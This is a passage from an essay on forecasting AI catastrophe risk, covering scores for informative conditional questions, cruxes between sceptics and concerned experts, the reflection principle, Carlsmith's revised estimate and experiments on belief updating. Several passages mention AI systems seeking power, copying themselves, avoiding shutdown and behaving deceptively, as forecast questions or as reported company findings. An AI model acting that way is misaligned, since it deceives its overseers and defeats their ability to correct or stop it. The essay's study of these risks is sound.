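This is how much the forecaster expects their log score to improve by using q instead of p, if q is the right credence. The log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

Someone who is almost sure that extinction won't happen has little left to learn, so every question gets a low score from them. To correct for this, the team divides the result by the most that any question could be worth to that person, which is the value of being told whether extinction will happen. This maximum is the *entropy* of their credence:

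H(p) = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and administrative disempowerment at 0.5%, and would move to 10% for extinction if the disempowerment happened. The calculation runs as follows:

1. By conservation of expected evidence, the credence in extinction without the disempowerment is (0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5%, or about 0.05%.
2. If the disempowerment happens, the divergence is 0.1 × ln(100) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999), or 0.367. Multiplied by its probability of 0.005, that gives 0.00183.
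3. If it doesn't happen, the divergence is 0.00015. Multiplying by 0.995 barely changes it.
4. The total is 0.00198. The entropy of a 0.1% credence is 0.00791, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

More than 90% of that score comes from an event the person gave a 1 in 200 chance. The other seven superforecasters thought the disempowerment more likely, at 18% on average, but if it happened, their estimates would stay about the same on average. Their scores averaged roughly 0.5%. The one high score raised the group's mean to 3.55%, the best result for any question with a 2030 deadline.

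### Mutual information and other measures

The formula above is the *mutual information* between the question and the outcome, which is the average fall in uncertainty about one when you learn the other:

I(U; C) = H(U) − [P(c) × H(U | c) + P(not c) × H(U | not c)]

Here C is the yes-or-no answer to the question, and H(U | c) is the entropy of the forecaster's credence after a yes. For any one person, value of information and mutual information therefore rank questions in the same order. Dividing by the maximum keeps that order but changes the average across people, because each person has a different maximum.

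Uncertainty falls only on average, and a particular observation can raise it. If the disempowerment happened, the superforecaster in the example would go from being nearly certain of survival to giving extinction a 10% chance. Mutual information is also symmetric, so learning whether extinction was coming would reduce this person's uncertainty about the disempowerment, on average, by as much as learning whether the disempowerment happened would reduce their uncertainty about extinction.

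In decision theory, "value of information" usually means how much better a person expects their decisions to be if they learn the answer first. Under that definition, a question whose answer would greatly change someone's forecast is worth nothing if they would act the same way whatever the answer. The study's score, by contrast, does not take decisions into account.

A forecaster could also measure the expected change in credence directly, and the choice of measure matters a lot when probabilities are small. The superforecaster's answers score 25% of the maximum under mutual information, about 50% if we use the average size of the change in percentage points, and about 5% if we square the changes, as Augenblick and Rabin do. All three measures are reasonable. Mutual information gives a lot of weight to a move from 0.1% to 10%, which suits someone who cares about the difference between a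 negligible risk and a serious one.

### Which questions scored highest

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts put it at 17%. The table gives each group's mean score as a percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
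| Administrative disempowerment, by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will become feasible and fairly cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
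| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Machines match human intelligence, by 2040 (from a platform) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm. The experts got more from questions about advanced abilities and *alignment* (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend). But within each group, there was no statistically significant difference between any two questions' scores.

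People can interpret the same words differently. If no aligned general AI exists by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this condition to mean that nobody had built general AI at all.

The interview questions were more informative than the popular ones from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters rated 13 interview questions, and nine of them scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Two platform questions, on whether AI will generate a full-length film and whether a language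 model will beat a top grandmaster at chess, scored 0.00%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the platforms. The same superforecasters had helped select most of the interview questions for informativeness, while the team chose the platform questions for popularity. People who write questions for platforms often want to know the answer for its own sake. The result still helps anyone choosing what to watch, because the questions that attract the most forecasters may have almost no bearing on the risk.

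A forecaster also can't add up the scores of several questions, because the answers may overlap. The team therefore gave seven superforecasters all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions: disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking. If all four events happened, their average estimate of extinction would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none did, it would fall to 0.3 times the earlier estimate.

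### Questions that could reconcile two sides

A question can matter to two people without bringing them any closer. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also use a *value of discrimination*, which compares the disagreement between two people now with the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer:

VOD = D(now) − [P(c) × D(if c) + P(not c) × D(if not c)]

D measures how much each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. P(c) is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the event. A negative result means they should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

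Percentage points are easier to follow. Suppose a worried person and a sceptic consider whether evaluators will find dangerous abilities in an AI model by 2030:

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the finding | 80% | 20% | |
| Risk estimate today | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Risk estimate after the finding | 23% | 3% | 20 |
| Risk estimate without the finding | 8% | 0.5% | 7.5 |

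With a compromise probability of 50%, the expected gap is 13.75 points, so the answer should narrow the gap by about five points. All of the narrowing comes from the case where evaluators find nothing. If they find something, both people become more worried and the gap grows slightly.

If the two people agree on the probability of the finding, the gap between their credences cannot be expected to shrink. Each person's later credence will, on average, equal their credence today, so the average difference between them equals today's difference. If some outcomes would reverse which of them has the higher credence, the average distance is larger still. The same result holds for the study's measure of disagreement. A *crux*, a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people towards each other, can therefore be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer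 is.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group had 11 experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

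The median concerned participant moved from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptic from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they changed their forecasts. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about alignment and progress in alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Many commonly discussed questions, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes for both groups.

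One of the strongest cruxes that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics, who mostly doubted theoretical arguments, would become more worried after such a demonstration, and the concerned group would become less worried if years of progress passed without one.

One of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. The institute says that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. This is true of people who expect much the same near future, but two people who expect very different things by 2030 could have a much stronger crux. However, the institute found that the events it examined up to 2030 explained little of the disagreement.

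The concerned participants and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100. They disagreed more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. No question that resolves by 2030 could settle much of this disagreement.

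Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This is reasonable, because peers may change their minds over evidence that a forecaster didn't think to list. But it helps little in deciding what to watch for, because it doesn't specify what would persuade the peers.

### When a warning could also make people safer

Some events are evidence of danger and also prompt people to reduce it. In the discussion of its summary of the conditional trees study, the Forecasting Research Institute answered a reader who wondered why the experts would be more worried after administrative disempowerment, since such a warning might alarm governments into acting.

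The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question, and that those experts may not have expected this kind of harm to prompt a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, by contrast, the concerned group would have lowered its estimate if escalating disasters had killed many people or done great damage, mainly because it expected people to respond.

A forecaster can deal with this by specifying the response too. The question about a million deaths, for example, resolves yes only if an expert panel finds that, within two years, the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident in the next three years by less than 10%. This condition makes the event rarer but makes the meaning of a yes much clearer. It also requires someone to convene the panel.

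### Scores built on tiny probabilities

A fair objection is that these scores depend on numbers nobody can estimate well. In the worked example, lowering the probability of disempowerment from 0.5% to 0.1% cuts the score from 25% to about 5%. If the probability stays at 0.5% but the superforecaster moves to 1% instead of 10%, the score drops below 1%.

The superforecasters' answers to the nearer-term questions were unstable. Most questions appeared in both the one-minute round and the longer survey two months later. For questions due by 2030, a person's two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The person who gave disempowerment 25% had given it 1.8% in the one-minute round. The same person went from 43% to 1.2% on the pathogen question, though its wording had changed between rounds. Scores for questions due after 2030 were far more stable, with a correlation of 0.99.

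Some forecasters also initially gave answers implying that the event and extinction were more likely to happen together than extinction was to happen at all, which is impossible. The survey software prompted them to revise, but this only makes the numbers consistent and doesn't show whether they are accurate.

McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean even when one person dominates it, because in such a small group an unusual opinion may represent a real faction. They also ran checks that give less weight to extreme scores. In one check, the power-seeking question beat the superforecasters' other later questions in 87% of simulated comparisons, although the question about a million deaths had a mean score four times that of the power-seeking question. A forecaster can have more confidence in a question that several people find moderately informative than in one that a single person finds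 decisive. For her own list, she could recalculate each score with her small probabilities a few times higher and lower, and keep the questions that still do well.

### Informative events that come too late

The most informative events may also come too late to be useful. The experts' questions for 2050 and 2070 scored 5.9% of the maximum on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.043) and didn't depend on any single question or person. The superforecasters' averages were close, at 1.5% and 1.2%.

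There is a mathematical reason to expect later events to score higher. If an early event affects the risk of extinction only by making a later event more likely, it can't carry more information about extinction than the later event does, because each uncertain step between an observation and the outcome can only lose information.

The experts' best question is whether aligned general AI will exist by 2070. It can't resolve as no before that year, but the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045. The superforecasters' top question can resolve as yes only after a million deaths.

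The value-of-information score doesn't account for time, so a forecaster has to do that herself. She could set a deadline after which an answer would no longer be useful, and compare only questions that can resolve before it. For a question that resolves later, she could also look for early events that would change her forecast. If she found none that would change it much, she would at least know to expect to decide without much evidence.

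### Which questions have resolved

Nobody appears to have formally resolved any of the main survey's questions by December 2026. McCaslin and colleagues posted four of the most informative questions and the extinction question on Metaculus in August 2024, and also posted them on Manifold. Few people made forecasts. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* at one point showed a forecast of 7.9% from 16 people, while Manifold's question of the same name stood at 34%. In the original study, the superforecasters said 16% and the experts 37%. An event's score depends partly on its probability, so disagreement this large makes the ranking less certain.

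One question, whether there will be a "deceptive behavior warning shot" by 2030, does seem to have been answered. The study's short summary describes a costly incident, after which developers or experts conclude that a leading company's AI system behaved deceptively. But the full criteria can be met in any of three ways, and the third requires only that a top AI company publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its state-of-the-art systems. Companies have since published such reports, so on a plain reading the answer is yes, even without a costly incident.

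The superforecasters gave this question a 32% chance and said that a yes would, on average, about triple their estimates of extinction. The experts gave it 66% and said that a yes would hardly change theirs. If the superforecasters were imagining a costly incident, their stated reaction doesn't fit what happened. When a question can resolve in several ways, the easiest will often happen first, and it may be the least informative. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration similarly complained that one criterion was much harder to meet than the others listed with it. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate probability and reaction for each way the question could resolve.

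Five of the original 75 questions are dated 2026 or 2027, but none reached the main survey. The answer to the 2026 question is yes if two of these three things are true: respectable journals have published three review articles written solely by AI, three apps written solely by AI are in commercial use, and over 70% of researchers who wrote highly cited mechanical engineering papers say they could not do their current research without AI. Checking the last condition requires a survey. Several other questions, including the one on pathogens, also depend on a survey or an expert panel, and they may never be answered unless somebody organises one.

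## Whether to trust the reaction you expect to have

Once a forecaster has chosen an observation to watch for, she predicts the credence she will hold after seeing it. She then has to decide how much that prediction should affect what she believes now. The argument for letting it count has three premises and a conclusion:

1. I will probably see X.
2. When I see X, I will hold credence c.
3. By then I will know more than I do now, and I will reason no worse.
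4. So c should already count in my forecast, weighted by the probability of X.

Experiments can test how well people predict their own credences, but not whether a person should defer to the credence she predicts. Philosophers have argued about that question for forty years. The answer depends on whether she will reason as well later as she does now.

### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* in a 1984 paper, "Belief and the Will". Write Cr₀(A) for your credence in a claim A today and Cr₁(A) for your credence in it at some later time. The principle is

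Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

If you suppose that you will later give A a credence of r, you should give it r now under that supposition. If you don't know which credence you will hold, you average over the possibilities, so your credence today equals the credence you expect to hold later.

This demands more than conservation of expected evidence, because it concerns the credence you will actually hold, whatever causes you to hold it.

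Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that all look fair to a person when she makes them but that together guarantee her a loss. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sets out the bets in general form, and the numbers from the GPT-6 example make them concrete. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that she will come to put doom at 50%. But she thinks that even if she does, doom will be only 20% likely. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can then make three bets with her:

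- Today, the bookmaker buys a ticket from her for $20. It pays $100 in the event of doom. They cancel the sale if she never comes to put doom at 50%.
- Also today, they bet on whether she will come to put doom at 50%. She wins $6 if she does and loses $24 if she doesn't.
- If she does reach 50%, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her for $50.

She considers each price fair, but she loses $24 either way. If she reaches 50%, she has sold the ticket for $20, bought it back for $50 and won $6 on the side bet. If she never reaches 50%, she loses $24 on the side bet. Carlsmith's version had no side bet, so his forecaster lost money only if GPT-6 turned out to be scary smart.

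David Christensen objected in 1991 that bets made at different times show only that a person's beliefs today conflict with her beliefs later. He saw nothing wrong with that, because he thought it was no worse than two people disagreeing.

Skyrms (1993) answered that the relevant kind of coherence applies to a strategy for changing one's beliefs, not to a pair of credences held on two different days. Briggs also rejects the objection, because nobody could plan if her earlier and later selves were no more coherent with each other than two strangers. These replies matter for forecasting from expected evidence because a list of stated reactions is such a strategy. A forecaster who writes down 20% while fully expecting to say 50% can't excuse this by saying that people may change their minds, because she holds both opinions today.

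### Drugs, forgetting and foreseen bias

However, the reflection principle has exceptions. The best known is Christensen's example of a hypothetical drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ tomorrow, the principle implies that you should be 99% confident now that you will be able to fly.

In William Talbott's example of forgetting, you are eating spaghetti, and you know that one day you will remember only that you have spaghetti at one dinner in ten. Your credence that you are eating spaghetti shouldn't drop to 10% now. In Patrick Maher's example, a magician named Persi probably knows how a coin landed, but he is so eloquent that he will convince you completely even if he is guessing. Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose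 his judgement when he heard the sirens. Van Fraassen also offered a more general defence of his view that did not rely on Dutch books.

Briggs keeps the principle but limits it to people who are certain of two things: that they will update by Bayes' rule, and that whatever they take themselves to have learned will be true. For them, and with a few idealising assumptions, reflection follows from the laws of probability. Hardly anyone can be certain of either, so Briggs adds a version for everybody else:

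Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Here D is the average amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence that your evidence will really support. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi knows the result. If he reports heads, the chance that he is right is 95%, because even if he is guessing, he has a 50% chance of being right. You will be 100% confident, so D is five points, and supposing today that he will convince you should bring your credence only to 95%. With LSQ, D is the whole increase in your confidence, so the confidence you expect to feel tomorrow should not change what you believe now.

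A forecaster can make the same correction. Say she expects to put doom at 50% if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, but thinks 20 of those percentage points would be panic. She should enter 30% in the calculation, which lowers her credence today from 42% to 26%. If she expects to underreact, D is negative and her credence today goes up.

Being fallible is not by itself a reason to ignore your later self. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe" who makes mistakes in weighing evidence but expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates. His D is zero, so he can follow the reflection principle without correction. To justify a correction, a forecaster needs a reason to think her errors will lean in one direction.

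She can't work out how large the lean is from the formula alone. Briggs compares the formula to Bayes' theorem, which expresses a hard-to-calculate quantity in terms of easier ones. The parts are easier in the magician's case, but for a reaction to an AI system that doesn't exist yet, estimating D may be as hard as estimating the risk.

One of Briggs's cases is closer to AI forecasting than the drug and magician cases are. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Luc Bovens devised the original version as an argument against reflection, since expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it. Briggs thinks that if the scientist expects the coming evidence to be true and not misleading,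 she should lower her confidence now. By the same reasoning, someone who has seen others become more worried after each new AI model, and thinks they were right to, has some evidence about what her own estimate should be.

### What the bets prove

Someone who expects to take LSQ is still vulnerable to van Fraassen's bets, so if she is reasoning well, being vulnerable to them does not prove that a person is reasoning badly. Briggs argues that the bets reveal *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent, rather than actual incoherence.

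Bets that reveal incoherence lose money in every possible situation, even those where the person makes the same bets but believes something else. The bets against the forecaster don't meet this condition. If she never reaches 50%, she makes only the two bets offered today and loses $24. Had she reached 50%, those two bets would have left her $26 ahead as long as doom never came, and she would have lost money only because her new credence would have led her to buy the ticket back. Believing that you may reason badly later isn't irrational if you have grounds for it.

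Michael Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reaches a similar result. The usual argument assumes that people are infallible in certain ways. Without that assumption, someone who breaks the reflection principle but always updates by Bayes' rule faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by any other rule still does. Van Fraassen responded to Rescorla in *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), almost four decades after proposing the principle. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) proposes using van Fraassen's principle for learning and other changes for the better, and a new, backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

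Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about the bets accept that a forecaster should defer to a later self who has learned more and reasoned well. She can follow this rule before they settle the dispute, but she has to judge whether her own later self will have done both.

### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith came to the question through a mistake in his own work. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divided the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

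| Premise | Probability | Running total | Running total if the systems are feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 21% | 32% |
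| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

He rounded the result to 5%. He called it highly unstable and asked readers to hold the numbers lightly.

Soon after releasing the report, he noticed that his estimates of a 5% risk overall and a 65% chance of the systems implied that he should expect to look at them and be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. He tried to imagine facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, and then billions of such machines. In his 2023 essay, he recalls that he expected to be very scared, "More than 8% scared." In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate was now above 10%.

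The 92% slightly overstates the confidence his old estimates implied. By the time billions of these machines are in use, the premise about incentives has also come true. The remaining four probabilities multiply to 9.9%, which implies about 90% confidence. The difference hardly affects his point, because he didn't expect to feel calm enough to match either figure.

His probabilities had been consistent with one another, but he had never compared the credence they implied for that later moment with the one he expected to have. The report had warned that people may find it difficult to imagine updating properly as they move through an argument with many steps.

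Carlsmith's prediction about his own fear had no number attached, so it could show that 5% was too low but not what the estimate should be instead. If he kept the 65% and expected to put the risk at 30% once the systems existed, his estimate should have been at least 19.5%. A total of exactly 10% would imply a risk of about 15% at that point, which may still reflect less fear than he expected to feel.

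### Believing and realising

Carlsmith argues that fear at the sight of a machine should count for something because believing a thing is different from realising it. Young men who sign up for a war may believe that the trenches will be horrible and that some of their friends will die, but surrounded by flags and clean uniforms they have not taken it in. Similarly, everyone knows that they will die some day, but a patient who looks at her own scans and hears a doctor give an estimate in months learns it again in a different way.

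He used to think that if the arguments about AI convinced him but he felt no dread, perhaps something was wrong with the arguments. He now gives his lack of dread less weight, because he has repeatedly caught his gut feelings lagging behind things he already knew. In 2023, he read about an experiment in which researchers placed 25 AI agents in a small simulated town, where the agents arranged a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it made him feel more inclined to think that we live in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

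He expects many people to make this mistake about AI sentience. They can predict today that AI systems will have charming human faces and will argue for their own sentience as well as any person could, so they should decide now how much that would prove and not be won over when it happens.

The examples of the soldier and the patient support Carlsmith's argument less than they seem to. A soldier at the front realises how bad it is to be a casualty. If he already knew his odds of becoming one, seeing a casualty gives him no reason to change them. Carlsmith says that a journalist may have the accurate count of casualties while the soldier knows what a casualty means. An estimate of the risk from AI is more like the journalist's count. The patient does get new information about how long she will live, but it comes from the scan rather than from her dread.

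A better reason to let realisation affect a probability is that the earlier estimate may have rested on a vague picture of the system. To estimate the risk given superintelligent AI, a forecaster has to imagine what such an AI would be like. Carlsmith admits that for years he failed to imagine even that people would simply talk to advanced AI and be understood. Someone who pictures a slightly better phone assistant will give a low number because she is estimating the risk from the wrong system. When the real system arrives, she can judge for the first time how hard it would be to control. So a forecaster has good reason to defer to her later self if her present picture is vague, but less reason if she has already thought through in detail what such a system could do.

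In the simulation example, Carlsmith's feelings moved when he read about the simulated town, although he had expected something like it. His feelings before and after can't both have been right about the evidence, but noticing the predictable shift doesn't show which were wrong. He might have been too dismissive beforehand, or a charming picture might have impressed him too much.

### Fear of flying and getting used to things

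A person who fears flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane. Carlsmith agrees that she shouldn't adopt the fear in advance. Her later self will be closer to the danger but will reason worse about it.

We know from the crash records of a great many flights that a passenger's terror has almost nothing to do with whether the plane is about to crash. Nobody has comparable records for superintelligent machines, so nobody can check whether fear of them rises and falls with the danger. Carlsmith says it is a judgement call whether to trust the reaction you expect to have, though he tends to trust his future self about the future, since that self will have far more data.

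Your later self can also be too calm. People soon got used to computers beating the best humans at chess. Carlsmith suspects that people imagine frightening AI as part of a strange and dramatic world. When it arrives, they are in the same apartment, wearing the same socks, with the same back pain, so they conclude that it can't be what they feared.

Carlsmith thinks a worried forecaster shouldn't trust her later fear but dismiss any later calm as habit. If he would count alarm on meeting advanced AI as evidence that he is too relaxed now, he also has to count relief as evidence that he is too worried now.

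Suppose a forecaster's credence is 11%, and she thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 2% after the next big model. These numbers are consistent, because 20% and 2% average to 11%. Now suppose she dismisses the 2% as complacency and decides that she should stay at 11% in that case. The average becomes 15.5%, so she raises today's credence to match. But then she should stay at 15.5% in that case too, which raises the average to 17.75%. If she keeps going, her credence approaches 20% without her having learned anything.

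A forecaster can trust her later self by default, whether she expects to become more afraid or calmer, unless she has a particular reason not to. The clearest reason is that something would cause the same reaction whether or not the danger was real, such as a phobia, exhaustion or a skilfully staged product launch. Another is that she has evidence now that she expects to lose sight of. Fear or calm is also suspect if she can't name anything she has learned that would explain it.

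Money and the people around us can distort judgement more slowly. Briggs gives the example of an agnostic considering a doctorate at "William James University", where the professors hold that people can choose what to believe. The student expects to graduate 90% confident that God exists. If the university would ruin the student's standards of evidence, that expectation should not affect the student's confidence today. If it would teach the student to notice evidence that agnostics miss, the expectation should count in full. If it would do some of each, the student should give the expectation partial weight.

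Carlsmith faced a similar decision in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that he seemed to be substantially more worried about misalignment than a typical Anthropic employee. He recognized that his new surroundings might be an echo chamber and that his salary and shares might bias him. To limit these effects, he planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or absorb a fall in the shares' value. It also helped that he had already published his main opinions.

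But he refused to promise that he would learn nothing that brought him closer to his colleagues' views, because he didn't think he had strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. He recommends the same policy for reactions to AI itself. The drawback is that if his estimate falls, he and his readers will have difficulty telling how much of the fall came from evidence.

### Potatoes, moods and old numbers

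All of this assumes that you have a definite credence to predict. Carlsmith imagines a person who is asked about a potato president and has no such credence. When her questioner calls her a bad Bayesian for changing her number, she replies that this is dumb, and Carlsmith agrees with her.

Carlsmith thinks arguments about the rough probability of AI doom are worth having. Still, a forecaster who can't predict her reaction precisely shouldn't invent a number for it. She can use a range. Someone who shares Carlsmith's 65%, and expects to put the risk between 10% and 40% once the systems exist, gets a minimum for today's estimate of between 6.5% and 26%. Even the low end of this wide range is above 5%.

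Moods also make a predicted reaction less definite. On some days Carlsmith can't see how AI could go well. On others he struggles to remember why anyone expects all the important AI systems to hide their intentions and then rise up together, which seems to him a very specific story. If Grace is right that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, then each mood involves a little forgetting, and Briggs's conditions fail in both. A forecaster would therefore do better to plan around the credence she expects to have settled on after a few ordinary weeks than the one she expects to hold on the evening of an alarming product launch.

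The opposite danger is to trust an earlier self too much. A sceptic might once have put the probability of AI doom at one in five million, but now see automated laboratories and demonstrations of deceptive AI and feel that 20% is about right. The old estimate implied at most a one in a million chance of ever making this millionfold increase. The sceptic might be tempted to settle on a much lower number to stay consistent with the old estimate.

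But the limit applies only if the old number was sound. If the sceptic thinks there is even a 1% chance that it was a careless guess, that explains the jump far better than a one in a million run of evidence. Carlsmith considered this possibility for his own 5% estimate. He had more than doubled it soon after publication, which had less than a 50% chance of happening if the 5% was sound. He thought he might have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but he also thought he might just have been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops" and try to do better.

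He suspects that people resist changing their minds more from embarrassment, group loyalty and concern for status than from respect for their old probabilities. He does give one reason to look again at an old number before dropping it. The person who chose it may have been tracking evidence that she has since forgotten.

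## Whether forecasters update as they said they would

To state a reaction in advance, a forecaster has to imagine evidence she hasn't seen. Economists have studied how well people do this, using puzzles that are much simpler than forecasting AI and have right answers the economists can calculate.

### Imagined and observed evidence

In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) gave 450 people in the UK ten versions of one puzzle. A computer chose bag A or bag B with equal probability and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held and estimated the probability that the computer had chosen bag A. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a £2 bonus.

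There were three groups of 150 participants. The first group saw the ball's colour before answering. The second answered before seeing it, for one colour that the computer named. The third also answered before seeing it, but for both colours on the same screen.

| Group | Average error, in percentage points | Response to evidence (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 | 0.76 |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 | 0.70 |
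| Imagined one colour | 11.2 | 0.63 |

The last column comes from fitting people's answers to a formula:

reported odds = (likelihood ratio)^α

An α of 1 means that people update as Bayes' rule prescribes, and a lower α means that they update too little. All three groups updated too little, and those who imagined one colour updated least. Their α was significantly lower than that of the people who saw the ball (p = 0.021), while the difference between the α values of 0.76 and 0.70 could be due to chance.

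We can apply these figures to the woman who put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and met evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12.25. Bayes' rule takes her to 20%. With an α of 0.63 she would predict a move to 9%, and with an α of 0.76 she would actually move to 12%. Both moves are smaller than Bayes' rule requires, but she would move further than she predicted. Carlsmith worried about an error in the same direction when he described someone who writes down 20% and then jumps to 50%, though her gap of three points is much smaller than the one he had in mind.

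Imagining both colours did no significant harm when blue and orange were equally informative. When one colour was more informative than the other, it increased the average error by 3.3 points, partly because people moved equally far for either colour in about 14% of these cases. A forecaster who is 80% sure that some AI system will appear makes the same mistake if she plans to go up ten points if it does and down ten if it doesn't. She would catch it if she checked her numbers against conservation of expected evidence.

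The same check would catch the worse mistake of updating in the same direction whichever result comes up, as Spee's witch-hunters did when they took opposite findings as evidence of guilt. In some of the puzzles, 14% of the people who imagined one colour at a time gave answers that moved the same way for blue as for orange, compared with 6% of those who saw the ball.

Before collecting the data, Aina and colleagues asked 38 economists whether people who imagined both colours would be more or less accurate than people who saw the ball. Fourteen expected imagining to make people more accurate, and only one expected it to make them less accurate.

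The experiment is a limited test of stated reactions because each participant was in only one group, so nobody's prediction was compared with their own later belief. Even a direct comparison would have been noisy, because people who saw the same evidence in two mirrored versions of a puzzle gave answers that differed by 12 points on average. The participants also knew every possible observation and its exact probability under each hypothesis, which nobody forecasting AI does.

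### Weak and strong evidence

Aina and colleagues deliberately left out weak evidence, and people react to it differently. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. When the decks were very similar, people reacted as if the card were about twice as informative as it was. They began to react too little once the more common suit made up roughly 60% of its deck (a likelihood ratio of 1.5).

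The proposed explanation is that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have to guess how strong it is. Knowing that their guess is rough, they pull it towards a medium strength, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence.

The pattern also appeared outside card games. In another experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices for options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the contracts had months to run. In the contracts' last two weeks, prices moved by the right amount or too little.

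If AI forecasters behave the same way, they will change their timelines too much after an ordinary product launch and too little after the few events that matter most. This is more likely for timelines than for risk estimates, because the explanation assumes that people know which way the evidence points. An impressive new model clearly suggests that advanced AI is closer, but it is less obvious whether it should make anyone more afraid, as the different reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed.

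### Predicting one's own feelings

Some stated reactions are predictions of how someone will feel. Carlsmith revised his 5% estimate because he expected to be scared. Psychologists call such predictions *affective forecasts*, and the best-known finding about them is the *impact bias*, a tendency to expect events to affect our feelings more strongly or for longer than they do.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) found in six studies that people overestimate how long they will feel bad after a misfortune. It argued that people don't notice how good they are at making themselves feel better. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews many later examples. Kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100, but a year afterwards they put the gain at 15. Healthy people expected to be miserable on dialysis,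 but dialysis patients were about as happy as healthy people.

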